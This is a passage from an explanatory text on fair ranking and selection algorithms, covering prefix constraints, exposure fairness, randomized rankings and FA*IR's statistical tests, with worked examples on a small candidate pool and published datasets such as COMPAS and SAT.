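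### When there is only a reference ranking

Sometimes an institution has a ranking but no scores, for example because a panel ranked the candidates directly. It can then look for the fair ranking closest to the panel's, where distance is the number of pairs of candidates whose order is reversed (the Kendall tau distance).

Ando and Yokoi give a formula for the case where the limits apply to a single prefix of length k. The smallest distance for a chosen set is the sum of its members' places in the reference ranking, minus k(k + 1)/2. N1, N2, P1 and P2 stood in places 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the distance is 14 − 10 = 4. The formula works because each chosen person moves up past everyone above them who was not chosen, and each overtaking reverses one pair. The institution therefore needs the permitted set with the smallest sum of places. This is the earlier selection problem with places instead of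 scores, and the same method solves it. Chakraborty, Das and colleagues show in *Fair Rank Aggregation* (2023) that this takes time proportional to the number of candidates.

When several prefixes have limits, the method starts with the longest prefix and works inwards. Suppose half of the top two and half of the top four must be protected. The first pass gives N1, N2, P1, P2 as the top four. The second pass moves one protected candidate into the top two, so the full list becomes N1, P1, N2, P2, N3, N4, P3, P4. Its distance is five, because one more pair has changed order than with a limit on the top four alone.

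The proof that this is optimal has needed two repairs. The 2022 version of the paper claimed a stronger result, but some of its steps failed because of rounding. Chakraborty and colleagues restricted the corrected version to prefixes whose lengths make every limit a whole number. In 2026, Ando and Yokoi pointed out that the corrected proof also needs more justification, because a swap it relies on might break the limit in some other prefix.

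Their own proof avoids such swaps. For each limited prefix, it orders the members of the greedy method's set and of any other permitted set by the reference ranking. The first member of the greedy set ranks at least as high as the first member of the other set, and the same holds for the second, the third and so on. By a known theorem about permutations, a chain of swaps then leads from the greedy ranking to any other permitted one, and each swap moves a lower-ranked person above a higher-ranked one. Every swap adds to the distance from the reference ranking, so the greedy ranking is the closest permitted one.

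The Monge condition implies that no swap in this chain can raise the discounted score. So if the reference ranking is the order by score, the closest fair ranking also has the highest discounted score, for any weights that decrease down the list.

This requires the best set for each prefix to be contained in the best set for the next longer one. Ando and Yokoi show that proportional targets meet this requirement when the limits are whole numbers, and that it also holds for some nested groups, such as countries within continents. It can fail if limits rise abruptly. For example, suppose two of the first three places must go to protected candidates, but there is no limit on the first two places. The best set of two is then {N1, N2}, while the best set of three is {N1, P1, P2}, which leaves out N2. In this case, the company can fix the rule by requiring at least one protected candidate in the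 first two places, which the rule already implies.

The problem becomes much harder with several panels. With two panels and no fairness constraint, either panel's ranking minimises the summed distance, because the distances from any ranking to the two add up to at least the distance between them. Under a group constraint, both rankings may be disallowed, and Ando and Yokoi prove that finding the best permitted compromise is NP-hard even for two panels. Combining the rankings first and then making the result fair guarantees only a summed distance of at most three times the minimum, as Chakraborty and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Ando and Yokoi reduce this factor to just over two when group limits apply to one prefix, and to 2.881 when they apply to several.

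### Limits on exposure

Prefix constraints count people above a cut-off, but they don't measure how much attention a group receives overall. Exposure measures this by adding up the attention each member's place is expected to receive, estimated here with DCG weights. In the order N1, N2, P1, P2, the unprotected pair has an exposure of 1 + 0.631 = 1.63 and the protected pair has 0.5 + 0.431 = 0.93.

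Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example with six job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by score gives the average man an exposure of 0.71 and the average woman 0.39. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower than the men's, but they get about 45% less exposure.

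For equal exposure, each pair in the company's list would need 1.28, half the total. No fixed order achieves this, because no two of the four weights add up to 1.28. The closest orders give one pair 1.43 and the other 1.13. The company therefore has to vary the order at random, for example by showing different lists to different recruiters.

Searching over all random mixtures of rankings would be hopeless for a large pool. Singh and Joachims instead work with x(i, j), the probability that candidate i is in place j. Eight candidates have 40,320 orders but only 64 such probabilities. The expected discounted score is the sum of q(i) × x(i, j) × v(j) over all candidates and places, and the method maximises it under these conditions:

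- each candidate's probabilities add up to 1;
- each place's probabilities add up to 1;
- no probability is negative;
- the average exposure is the same for both groups, where a candidate's exposure is the sum of x(i, j) × v(j) over all places.

The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but the company needs actual rankings, which it can get with the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition. This procedure finds a ranking that puts every person in a place where the table gives them a positive probability. It assigns that ranking as much probability as the table allows, subtracts that amount from the corresponding entries, and repeats until the table is all zeros. For N candidates, the procedure needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 50 for the eight applicants.

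Suppose the table for the four interviewees looks like this.

| Candidate | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| N2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

It decomposes into N1, P1, P2, N2 and P1, N1, N2, P2, each with probability one half. In the first list, the unprotected pair has an exposure of 1.43 and the protected pair 1.13, and in the second the figures are reversed. Each pair's average exposure is 1.28. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search sees the same list.

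This even mixture has an expected discounted score of 215.5. Solving the linear programme gives a slightly better mixture, which uses the order N1, P1, N2, P2 with a probability of 41% and P1, N1, N2, P2 with a probability of 59%, and scores 215.6. The best fixed order of these four people scores 220.9, so equal exposure lowers the score by about 2.4%. Requiring less than full equality would lower it by less, and the resulting compromises form a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that can't be made fairer without losing quality.

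In Singh and Joachims's experiment with the six job applicants, equal exposure lowers the discounted score by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But the constraint doesn't depend on relevance. If the women's scores fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still produce the same mixture, and roughly every other position would go to someone almost irrelevant to the employer.

One response is to make exposure proportional to merit. Singh and Joachims's disparate treatment constraint requires the ratio of average exposure to average relevance to be the same for every group. The two unprotected interviewees average 92.5 points and the two protected ones 74, so the unprotected pair receives 1.25 times as much exposure. The best mixture then has an expected score of about 218.1, losing roughly half as much as equal exposure does. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes this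 proportionality as a common aim of current fairness measures, which often penalise departures from it instead of forbidding them. Because the ratio uses uncorrected scores, any bias in them affects the exposure each group is due.

Equal treatment of groups also doesn't ensure equal treatment of individuals. Singh and Joachims observe that exposure falls steeply from one member of a group to the next, even when their scores are close. Their programme can treat each person as a group of one, but this adds many more constraints.

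### Fair on average or fair in every list?

The exposure constraint holds for the average over all lists but guarantees little about any single list. All the random rankings below give both groups the same expected exposure.

| Random ranking | Protected candidates in the first two places | Expected discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| N1, P1, N2, P2 (41%) or P1, N1, N2, P2 (59%) | Always 1 | 215.6 |
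| N1, P1, P2, N2 or P1, N1, N2, P2 (50% each) | Always 1 | 215.5 |
| N1, N2, P1, P2 or P1, P2, N2, N1 (50% each) | 0 or 2 | 214.5 |
| N1, N2, N3, N4 or P1, P2, P3, P4 (50% each) | 0 or 2 | 201.2 |

In the last row, the company interviews either no protected candidates or only protected candidates. Adding the group constraint to the linear programme doesn't solve the problem, because that constraint would also hold only on average.

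A better decomposition may not help either. The third row comes from a table of probabilities that Celis and colleagues use as a counterexample. N1 is first or fourth, N2 second or third, P1 first or third, and P2 second or fourth, each with probability one half. On average, one protected candidate is in the first two places, but only two lists fit the table, and neither has exactly one there. If N1 is first, P1 must be third, so the list is N1, N2, P1, P2, with no protected candidates in the first two places. If N1 is fourth, the list is P1, P2, N2, N1, with two.

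Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, note that when a random ranking meets a group target on average, the number of group members in the first k places typically varies by about √k, which grows with the length of the list and is about three people for a first page of ten. They argue that this variation is unacceptable where the law may require each list to meet the target.

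Their algorithm guarantees each candidate at least a specified probability of appearing on each page of results, which protects individuals whose scores are uncertain. It also guarantees that every list it draws meets the group limits on each page. These guarantees can reduce quality, by an amount whose bound depends on how steeply attention falls within a page. For pages of k places, the expected discounted score is at least (v(1) + … + v(k)) / (k × v(1)) times the best possible. If each pair of places must include one candidate from each of two groups, this factor is (1 + 0.631)/2, or about 0.81. In their experiments, the loss was at most 6% compared with methods that don't give both guarantees.

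Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, go further and avoid comparing scores across groups at all, since those comparisons may be biased. They ask for three properties:

1. Members of the same group appear in their in-group order.
2. Every permitted combination of group sizes is equally likely, and no other combination occurs.
3. Given the group sizes and the places already filled, any two groups are equally likely to take the next two places in either order.

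Only one way of drawing lists has all three properties. It picks the group sizes at random from the permitted combinations, picks a random order of groups, and then fills each group's places with its strongest members. For k places and ℓ groups, the exact algorithm takes about k²ℓ steps. If a group must have between L and U of the k places, its chance of getting any particular place lies between L/k and U/k. This includes first place, which a fixed list would always give to the same group.

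If the company requires exactly two protected candidates, the method draws each of the six possible orders of the two groups with probability one sixth. Exposure is equal on average, and the expected discounted score is 215.2, only 0.4 points below the linear programme's. That small difference depends on the scores in this pool. The method doesn't use the score gap between the groups, so it would draw the same orders if the protected candidates had scored 20. The results also depend on how the company words its rule. With a minimum of two protected candidates and no maximum, the method would select two, three or four equally often, an average of three. Even with exactly two, the first two candidates come from the same group in one third of the lists, although the method has an extension for limits on prefixes.

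*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that random selection can sometimes satisfy a rule in every draw without lowering the objective. It studies grant funding, where reviewers can place a proposal's quality only within a range. The rule is that a funder should never reject one proposal and fund another if the whole range of the first lies above that of the second. The selection probabilities that are best on average may break this rule in some draws, but the paper gives an adjustment that prevents this in about n² steps for n proposals. The common practice of drawing lots among all proposals above a threshold does not guarantee this. However, the rule concerns individual proposals, and the result doesn't carry over to group limits on rankings, where tables such as the one from Celis and colleagues have no fair decomposition.

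Both approaches are still in use. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) implements a ranker of each kind for the search step that supplies documents to a language model. One ranker draws a new order each time, with a setting that controls how evenly it spreads exposure. The other builds each list so that about half its documents are about women.

An average is a better guide to the actual results when more lists are drawn. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) describes a fair ranking task at TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems, in which each system had to return 100 lists for every query. Over 100 independent draws from the mixture in the third row of the table, the share of lists that begin with two protected candidates would typically be within about five percentage points of one half. A company that fills one post draws only one list, and with the same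 mixture there is an even chance that this list has no protected candidate in the first two places.

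## Can one list be best in both membership and order?

FA\*IR prioritizes reducing selection loss over reducing ordering loss. With one protected group, it finds the best permitted list under that priority. Another permitted list may have a smaller ordering loss, but only because it leaves out strong candidates who would otherwise have been ranked too low. With several protected groups, there is no single best list.

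### Four conditions in order of priority

Zehlike and colleagues look for a list of k people that meets four conditions:

1. The list respects in-group order.
2. Every prefix contains enough protected candidates to pass a statistical test.
3. Among the lists that meet conditions 1 and 2, the selection loss is as small as possible.
4. Among the lists that also meet condition 3, the ordering loss is as small as possible.

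Celis and colleagues take the limits on each prefix as given. FA\*IR instead derives them from a single target share p, such as 40%.

The test behind the second condition compares a ranking with one produced by tossing a biased coin for each place. With probability p, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise to the best remaining unprotected one. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich proposed this way of generating fair rankings in 2016. The number of protected candidates in the first i places then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting at most x of them is

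F(x; i, p) = the sum of C(i, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(i − j) for j from 0 to x,

where C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of i. A prefix with x protected candidates passes if F(x; i, p) is greater than α, the significance level. The smallest x that passes is the minimum for that prefix, written m(i). For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimums are as follows.

| Length of prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
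|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected candidates required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In three tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting no protected candidate is 12.5%, which is above 10%, so the first three places need none. In four tosses the chance is 6.25%, so the first four places need one. The chance of getting at most one in seven tosses is also 6.25%, so the requirement rises to two at place 7. The chance of getting at most two in nine tosses is 9.0%, so the requirement rises to three at place 9.

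Search results from the job platform XING show how the test works on real lists. With p = 0.4, the first five places must include at least one member of the minority gender, and the first nine at least two. For copywriters, the only woman in the first ten is seventh, so the list fails at place 5. For economists, a woman comes first and nine men follow, so the list fails at place 9. The list of market research analysts, where men are the minority, has two men in the first ten and passes. It would fail with p = 0.5, which requires at least three in the first ten.

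The test accepts any shortfall that chance could plausibly explain, so on short lists it requires much less than the target share. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, two protected candidates out of ten are enough. An institution with a legal minimum of 40% therefore can't meet that minimum by setting p to 0.4. It would need a p of about 0.6, at the same α, to guarantee four places out of ten.

### Why many tests need a stricter standard of proof

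Each test rejects a fair ranking at most 10% of the time. But a ranking has to pass a test at every prefix, and each test is another chance to fail. The table shows how often a ranking made by tossing a fair coin breaks at least one of the minimums above.

| Length of list | Minimums that apply | Fair rankings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 by place 4 | 6.3% |
| 7 | also 2 by place 7 | 9.4% |
| 9 | also 3 by place 9 | 12.9% |
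| 12 | also 4 by place 12 | 14.6% |

The second row also counts the rankings that pass at place 4 but fail at place 7. These have exactly one protected candidate in the first four places (probability 1/4) and none in the next three (probability 1/8), so they add about 3.1 percentage points. Zehlike and colleagues' method does the same calculation for lists of any length. It divides the list into blocks that end where the minimum rises. In this example, the blocks have four, three, two and three places. After each block, the method keeps the probability of each possible number of protected candidates so far and drops the numbers below the minimum. The probabilities left after the last block add up to the probability that a fair ranking passes.

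The institution then replaces α in the individual tests with a smaller value, α_c, chosen so that the whole procedure rejects a fair ranking with probability α. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, α_c is 0.0313 for a list of 40, 0.0207 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

Šidák's correction, a standard formula for independent tests, would overcorrect. For twelve places it gives an α_c of about 0.0087, which requires only one protected candidate by place 7 and two by place 11. A fair ranking would then fail 1.1% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The tests aren't independent, because the first nine places include the first seven, so a ranking that fails one test is likely to fail others.

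Short lists are also a problem because the minimums are whole numbers, so lowering α_c changes them in jumps. For twelve places and p = 0.5, one set of minimums (one by place 4, two by place 7, three by place 10) rejects 11.1% of fair rankings. The next more lenient set (one by place 5, two by place 8, three by place 10) rejects 7.5%, so no α_c gives exactly 10%. The 2017 paper found no suitable α_c for a list of 40 when p was 0.4 or less. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) solves this by searching over the possible sets of minimums instead of over α_c. Its method computes the exact rejection rate of each set it tries and keeps the one closest to α, which for twelve places is the set with 11.1%.

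### A stricter test for small pools

Coin tosses are a good model when the pool is much larger than the list. In the company's pool of eight, each protected candidate who is listed leaves fewer for the lower places. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues therefore replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing people at random from a fixed pool without putting them back. Counts far from the average are less likely under this model, so the same α gives higher minimums.

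| Length of prefix (four of eight protected, α = 0.1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the binomial test (p = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Required by the hypergeometric test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the company draws three people from its pool at random, it gets no protected candidate in 4 of 56 cases, or 7.1%. The hypergeometric test therefore requires one protected candidate by place 3, one place earlier than the binomial test does.

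The prefixes overlap here too, and Cartier van Dissel and colleagues correct for this by simulation. They shuffle the pool many times and record each shuffled ranking's lowest probability across its tests. They then set α_c so that a share α of these lowest probabilities is at or below it. Keeping the error to at most 0.001 takes about 1.5 million shuffles, but the same set of shuffles works for every list length.

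They recommend the hypergeometric test when the list takes a large share of the pool, such as 30 of 50 applicants, or when the protected group is very small. The binomial test is more practical when the pool is huge or its size is unknown, as in a web search. The two tests can give different results. In one cohort of students at an elite university, ranked by grades, roughly the bottom 30% were all men. Under the hypergeometric test, only 1.68% of random shuffles would be this uneven, so the ranking was rejected as unfair. It passed the binomial test.

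### The algorithm

Like the greedy method of Celis and colleagues, FA\*IR fills the list from the top, choosing the best remaining candidate at each position unless the prefix minimum requires a protected one.

For the company's pool with k = 4, p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the binomial test requires at least one protected candidate in the first four places and sets no minimum for the first one, two or three. The correction changes nothing, because there is only one minimum to meet and a fair ranking fails it 6.25% of the time, which is already below α.

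1. No protected candidate is required yet. N1 (95) has a higher score than P1 (78) and takes first place.
2. N2 (90) takes second place for the same reason.
3. N3 (85) takes third place.
4. The first four places need a protected candidate and the list has none, so P1 takes fourth place ahead of N4 (80).

The result is N1, N2, N3, P1, with a selection loss of 2 and an ordering loss of 0. The hypergeometric test would move P1 up to third place. The list would contain the same four people, but the ordering loss would be 7 because N3 would rank below P1.

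The algorithm takes time proportional to n + k log k for n candidates. It always succeeds if each group has at least k members. If there are too few protected candidates, the top of the list meets the minimums but the lower places may not.

### Why no permitted list does better

FA\*IR meets the first two conditions by construction, because it takes each group in score order and keeps every prefix at or above its minimum. The proof for the third condition starts from the two people who determine the selection loss. Let x be the lowest-scoring person on the list and y the highest-scoring person left out, and suppose y has the higher score.

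The algorithm takes a weaker candidate over a stronger one only when a minimum forces it to. So x is protected, y is unprotected, and the minimum at x's place already requires as many protected candidates as the whole list contains. Every other permitted list must have at least that many protected candidates. Because permitted lists follow in-group order, each one includes x, and because it has no more room for unprotected candidates than FA\*IR's list, it leaves out y. Every permitted list therefore has the gap between x and y, so none has a smaller selection loss.

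The same argument, applied to a prefix of the list, supports the fourth condition. Suppose FA\*IR's list has x at place j, above a stronger candidate y. The minimum at place j forced this, so every permitted list has x in its first j places and y outside them. Any permitted list with the same members must therefore rank y below x, so its ordering loss can't be smaller.

The argument also applies to permitted lists with different members. In any permitted list, y is either below x or off the list. If y is below x, the gap between them counts as an ordering loss, and if y is off the list, it counts as a selection loss. No permitted list can therefore make the larger of the two losses smaller than FA\*IR does, and in that sense FA\*IR's list is best in both membership and order.

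### What happens if order comes first?

The result is very different if the company minimises the ordering loss first and the selection loss second. Suppose it only requires at least one protected candidate in the first two places. (The binomial test gives this rule for p = 0.5 and an uncorrected α of 0.25.) Twelve lists of four meet this rule and keep each group in its original order. The table shows the best order for each possible number of protected candidates.

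| List | Selection loss | Ordering loss | Total loss | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, P1, N2, N3 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 225.8 |
| N1, P1, N2, P2 | 15 | 12 | 17 | 219.4 |
| N1, P1, P2, P3 | 30 | 0 | 47 | 205.1 |
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | 45 | 0 | 92 | 173.7 |

With selection first, the company gets N1, P1, N2, N3, where N2 is one place below the weaker P1. With ordering first, it gets N1, P1, P2, P3, whose scores fall down the list from 95 to 60, so the ordering loss is zero. The company achieves this by dropping N2 and N3, so N2's low placement no longer counts towards the loss, but N2 also loses the interview.

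Ordering loss compares only people on the list, so excluding a strong candidate can reduce it. Selection loss can't be reduced this way because it depends only on who is on the list. This is a good reason to put selection first. The first list also does much better on total loss and discounted score.

There is no compromise between the two priorities in this pool. Of the twelve permitted lists, only (N1, P1, N2, N3) and (N1, P1, P2, P3) are on the Pareto frontier for the two losses. The second list in the table is off the frontier because it has the same ordering loss as the first and a larger selection loss.

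### How much quality did FA\*IR lose on real data?

Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR on several datasets with α = 0.1, usually setting p to a multiple of 0.1 near the protected group's share of the pool. They compared it with the colour-blind ranking and with a 2015 method by Michael Feldman and colleagues. Feldman's method replaces each protected candidate's score with that of the unprotected candidate at the same relative position in the unprotected group, then ranks everyone by the new scores. For instance, a protected candidate who outscores 90% of their group gets the score of an unprotected candidate who outscores 90% of theirs.

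Three of the tests used these data:

- COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The task was to list the 1,000 people least likely to reoffend out of about 18,000, for example to consider them for a pardon. African Americans were the protected group.
- German Credit, with credit ratings for 1,000 people. The task was to list the best 100, with people under 25 as the protected group.
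- SAT, the US college admissions test. The task was to list the best 1,500 of 1.6 million test takers, with women as the protected group.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the losses below use the same scale. NDCG is a ranking's discounted score divided by that of the colour-blind ranking. The last column shows how many places the person with the largest ordering loss fell.

| Data | Method | Protected share of list | NDCG | Selection loss | Ordering loss | Places lost |
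|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Colour-blind | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 46% | 0.986 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 319 |
| | Feldman | 51% | 0.978 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 393 |
| German Credit, under 25 | Colour-blind | 9% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | FA\*IR, p = 0.2 | 15% | 0.998 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 7 |
| | Feldman | 15% | 0.995 | 0.046 | 0.166 | 8 |
| SAT, women | Colour-blind | 49% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
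| | FA\*IR, p = 0.6 | 57% | 0.9996 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 365 |
| | Feldman | 56% | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 241 |

In the COMPAS experiment, FA\*IR nearly doubled the share of African Americans and lost 1.4% of the discounted score. The share reached 46% rather than the target proportion p of 0.5 because FA\*IR's statistical test allows a shortfall. With 1,000 places and an α_c of 0.0096, the minimum is about 463 African Americans.

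FA\*IR had smaller losses than Feldman's method here, but the two results aren't quite comparable because Feldman's list had more African Americans on it, and each additional reserved place adds at least as much loss as the one before. In the German Credit test, both lists had 15% young people and the selection losses were identical. The theory predicts this, because when both methods respect in-group order, the number of protected candidates determines who is on the list. FA\*IR's advantage in that test was in the ordering loss, which was about a quarter of Feldman's.

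Feldman's method had a smaller selection loss than FA\*IR only in the SAT test, where its list also had slightly fewer women. If the researchers divided scores by the maximum of 2,400 points, the selection losses were 20 points for FA\*IR and 10 for Feldman's method. Scores in the data are in steps of 10, so the difference is a single step.

The two methods also differ when a protected group is already overrepresented. Women were 19% of the COMPAS pool but 28% of the colour-blind list. With women as the protected group and p = 0.2, FA\*IR kept the share at 28% because it enforces only a minimum. Feldman's method cut it to 19% because it gives both groups the same distribution of scores.

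FA\*IR is still a standard point of comparison. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a commonly used method for re-ranking people and includes it in its evaluation.

### Who pays for the fairness constraint?

One person in the COMPAS test fell 319 places, but NDCG stayed high at 0.986 because it gives most weight to the top of the list, where few people moved. A long fall also doesn't always mean a large gap in scores. The 365-place fall in the SAT test corresponds to an ordering loss of only 0.017, because so many people have nearly the same score.

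Some of these falls are unavoidable. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (2020) proves a lower bound on how far a ranking must push people down if every block of k places has to meet group limits. It also gives an algorithm that meets those limits while restricting how far people fall.

Another option is to draw the list at random so that people share the losses. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, give an example with four men and four women, in which each gender must fill at least half the places, rounded down, in every prefix of three or more. In the fair ranking closest to score order, only the two lower-scoring men lose places, one of them dropping one place and the other two. García-Soriano and Bonchi instead choose among several rankings that meet the group constraint, with probabilities that make the worst-off person's expected loss as small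 as possible. Each of the four men then loses three quarters of a place on average.

This spreads the same three lost places evenly, but it breaks FA\*IR's first condition because in-group order holds only on average. Some of the rankings put a weaker man above a stronger one, and one puts the fifth-best candidate first. García-Soriano and Bonchi argue that a lottery can still be fair when there is only one draw, as in university admissions, because everyone can check the probabilities beforehand, though a man who falls several places in that draw may not be satisfied with this.

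### Several protected groups

Running FA\*IR separately for each protected group doesn't work well. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* with a list of ten credit applicants. Older white applicants are unprotected, while younger white and older Black applicants form two protected groups, each with a 30% target. Each target requires one candidate from its group by place 7, so the separate runs reserve the same place for both groups. If that place goes to a younger white applicant, the first older Black applicant falls from ninth to tenth.

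Merging the two groups into one with a 60% target causes another problem, because the protected places go first to whichever group has the higher scores. In the example, three older Black applicants come before the first young white applicant, who is ninth.

The extension therefore replaces the coin with a die with one side per group, and the binomial with the multinomial distribution. A prefix passes if the probability that every protected group gets at most its observed number of places is greater than α.

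Suppose P1 and P2 belong to group B, P3 and P4 belong to group A, each group has a target of one third, and α is 0.1. Without a correction, the test works as follows.

- The first two places need no protected candidate, because two rolls produce none with probability 1/9, or 11.1%.
- Three rolls produce none with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, so the first three places need one protected candidate from either group.
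- In the first four places, one candidate from one group and none from the other is no longer enough, because the probability is 5/81, or 6.2%. Two from A, two from B, or one from each will do.

With one protected group, every prefix has a single minimum, because one of any two different counts is always smaller. With two groups, A and B, a prefix can have several minimums, because some combinations can't be ordered this way. For example, two from A and none from B is neither more nor less than one from each. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues store the minimums in a tree with one level for each place in the list. Each path from the root to the last level is a different way to fill the list fairly.

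The algorithm follows the most probable path under the die, breaking ties at random, and its choice of path affects who gets an interview. In the example, one candidate from each group has a probability of 25.9%, compared with 13.6% for two from the same group.

| Protected candidates in the first four places | List | Total loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from B | N1, N2, P1, P2 | 17 | 15 |
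| One from each (most likely) | N1, N2, P1, P3 | 27 | 25 |
| Two from A | N1, N2, P3, P4 | 55 | 35 |

The most likely path loses 10 points more than the best one by either measure. The tie at place 3 can also put P3 above P1, which adds an ordering loss of 18.

### Why not choose the path with the least loss?

The algorithm could easily compare the paths and take the one with the smallest losses. Zehlike and colleagues decline to do this because it would assume that scores mean the same thing in every protected group. In their example, Black women and white women perform equally, but bias lowers the Black women's scores more, so the path with the smallest losses would favour white women. The goal in their problem statement is therefore "high" selection and ordering utility, whereas the goal in the 2017 paper was the best possible.

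The algorithm doesn't fully follow this principle. When no minimum applies, it takes the highest scorer from all groups together, which is a direct comparison between groups. This is why N1 and N2 get the first two places in the example. The losses the paper reports are also gaps between people in different groups. The random method of Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis follows the principle more consistently.

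Because of the branching, one group can partly make up for another. For example, a list with two candidates from A and none from B passes the test in the first four places. Zehlike and colleagues point out that this compensation is limited, and that following the most likely path avoids extreme imbalances. An institution that uses the test only to check existing lists doesn't have that protection.

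### What did the extension achieve?

The clearest test used a smaller version of the COMPAS data, with 6,173 people and a list of 500. The protected groups were people aged 25 to 45 and people under 25, with targets equal to their shares of the pool (57% and 22%). The colour-blind list included nobody under 25. The exposure figures below are sums of DCG weights, which total about 71 across the whole list.

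| Method | Exposure gained, aged 25–45 | Exposure gained, under 25 | NDCG lost | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FA\*IR, both groups merged | 21.6 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Extended FA\*IR | 8.0 | 14.1 | 3.5% | 0.21 |
| Continuous Fairness Algorithm | 24.3 | 15.9 | 3.8% | 0.19 |

The original version lost almost no quality, but it did not help people under 25. The extension gave them about a fifth of all exposure, close to their share of the pool.

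The Continuous Fairness Algorithm, an earlier method by Zehlike and other colleagues, shifts the scores of all groups towards a common distribution. It gave both groups more exposure with a similar trade-off, but it did not preserve the order within groups. The strongest unprotected person, third in the colour-blind ranking, fell off the list, while another unprotected person, ranked 341st, stayed on it in last place. Zehlike and colleagues suspect that the method handles ties badly.

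Losses were much larger when the targets were far above a group's share of the pool. Another COMPAS test used a list of 300 places and three protected groups: young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour. The list lost 1.8% of its NDCG when each group's target equalled its share of the pool, and 18% when the target was 25% for each group. Young white women made up only 1.2% of the pool, or about 74 people, so filling a quarter of the list with them meant including nearly all of them.

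Merging protected groups can also hide a shortage of places for one of them. In a German Credit test with five protected groups defined by sex and age, the original FA\*IR changed nothing because the merged group already had enough places. The extension gave every protected group at least slightly more exposure and reduced NDCG by 1.9%.

Computing time is the main practical obstacle. The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the list. There is also no known formula for the corrected α_c, so the program has to build trees repeatedly and test each one on 10,000 simulated rankings. For 100 places and six protected groups, this takes several weeks. An institution can reuse the tree for any pool, but has to start again if the targets change. The simulation is also slightly imprecise, so Zehlike and colleagues recommend the original version when there is only one protected group.

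### Groups that need a cut-off

Both versions need to know who is in which group, which is awkward for an attribute such as age, where the groups depend on the chosen cut-off. The 2017 paper ran the German Credit test with cut-offs of 25 and 35, so a 26-year-old was protected only in the second test. With people under 25 as the protected group, the colour-blind list had 9% protected candidates and FA\*IR raised this to 15%. With people under 35, the colour-blind list had 24% and FA\*IR, now with p = 0.6, raised this to 50%.

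Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, avoid cut-offs by comparing pairs of people. They call a ranking fair when the older person ranks higher in about as many pairs as the younger person does. Their algorithm starts from the score order and swaps neighbours until the two counts are close enough. They prove that it reverses as few pairs as possible, and in their experiments it balanced fairness and quality better than methods that divide people into groups.

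However, the method solves the fair ranking problem, in which everyone gets a place, and sets no prefix minimums. A swap at the bottom of the list improves the measure as much as a swap at the top. If all swaps carry the same penalty, the algorithm may pick any that help, so a ranking can become fair by this measure without any change to the first k places.

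## What if the number to be selected is not fixed?

A bank that approves loans doesn't have a fixed number of applicants to select, and the losses defined for a fixed k don't determine how many it should approve.

### Why accepting everyone looks perfect

In the company's pool, nine sets have a selection loss of zero: the empty set, N1 alone, N1 and N2, and so on down the score order to all eight candidates. Nobody outside any of these sets scored higher than anybody in it. Each set's total loss is also zero, because it is the best set of its size.

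Adding a fairness requirement doesn't help. Suppose the company must accept the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity or statistical parity. Only two of the nine sets satisfy it, the one with nobody and the one with everybody, so combining this rule with selection utility, as Zehlike and colleagues suggest, leaves only those two perfect answers. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same gap in classification, where demographic parity allows any share of positive decisions from 0% to 100%, provided the share is the same in every group.

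The institution therefore has to specify something else, such as the benefit and cost of accepting each person, or a limit on its capacity.

### A cost for each person accepted

Suppose that for each person it accepts, the company gains points equal to that person's score, q(i), and loses 75 points. The net value of a set is then the sum of q(i) − 75 over its members. Without a group constraint, the company should accept everyone who scores above 75, namely N1 to N4 and P1, for a net value of 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 53.

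This set includes all the unprotected candidates but only a quarter of the protected ones. Equal selection rates leave five options.

| Accepted from each group | Net value | Change from adding the last pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
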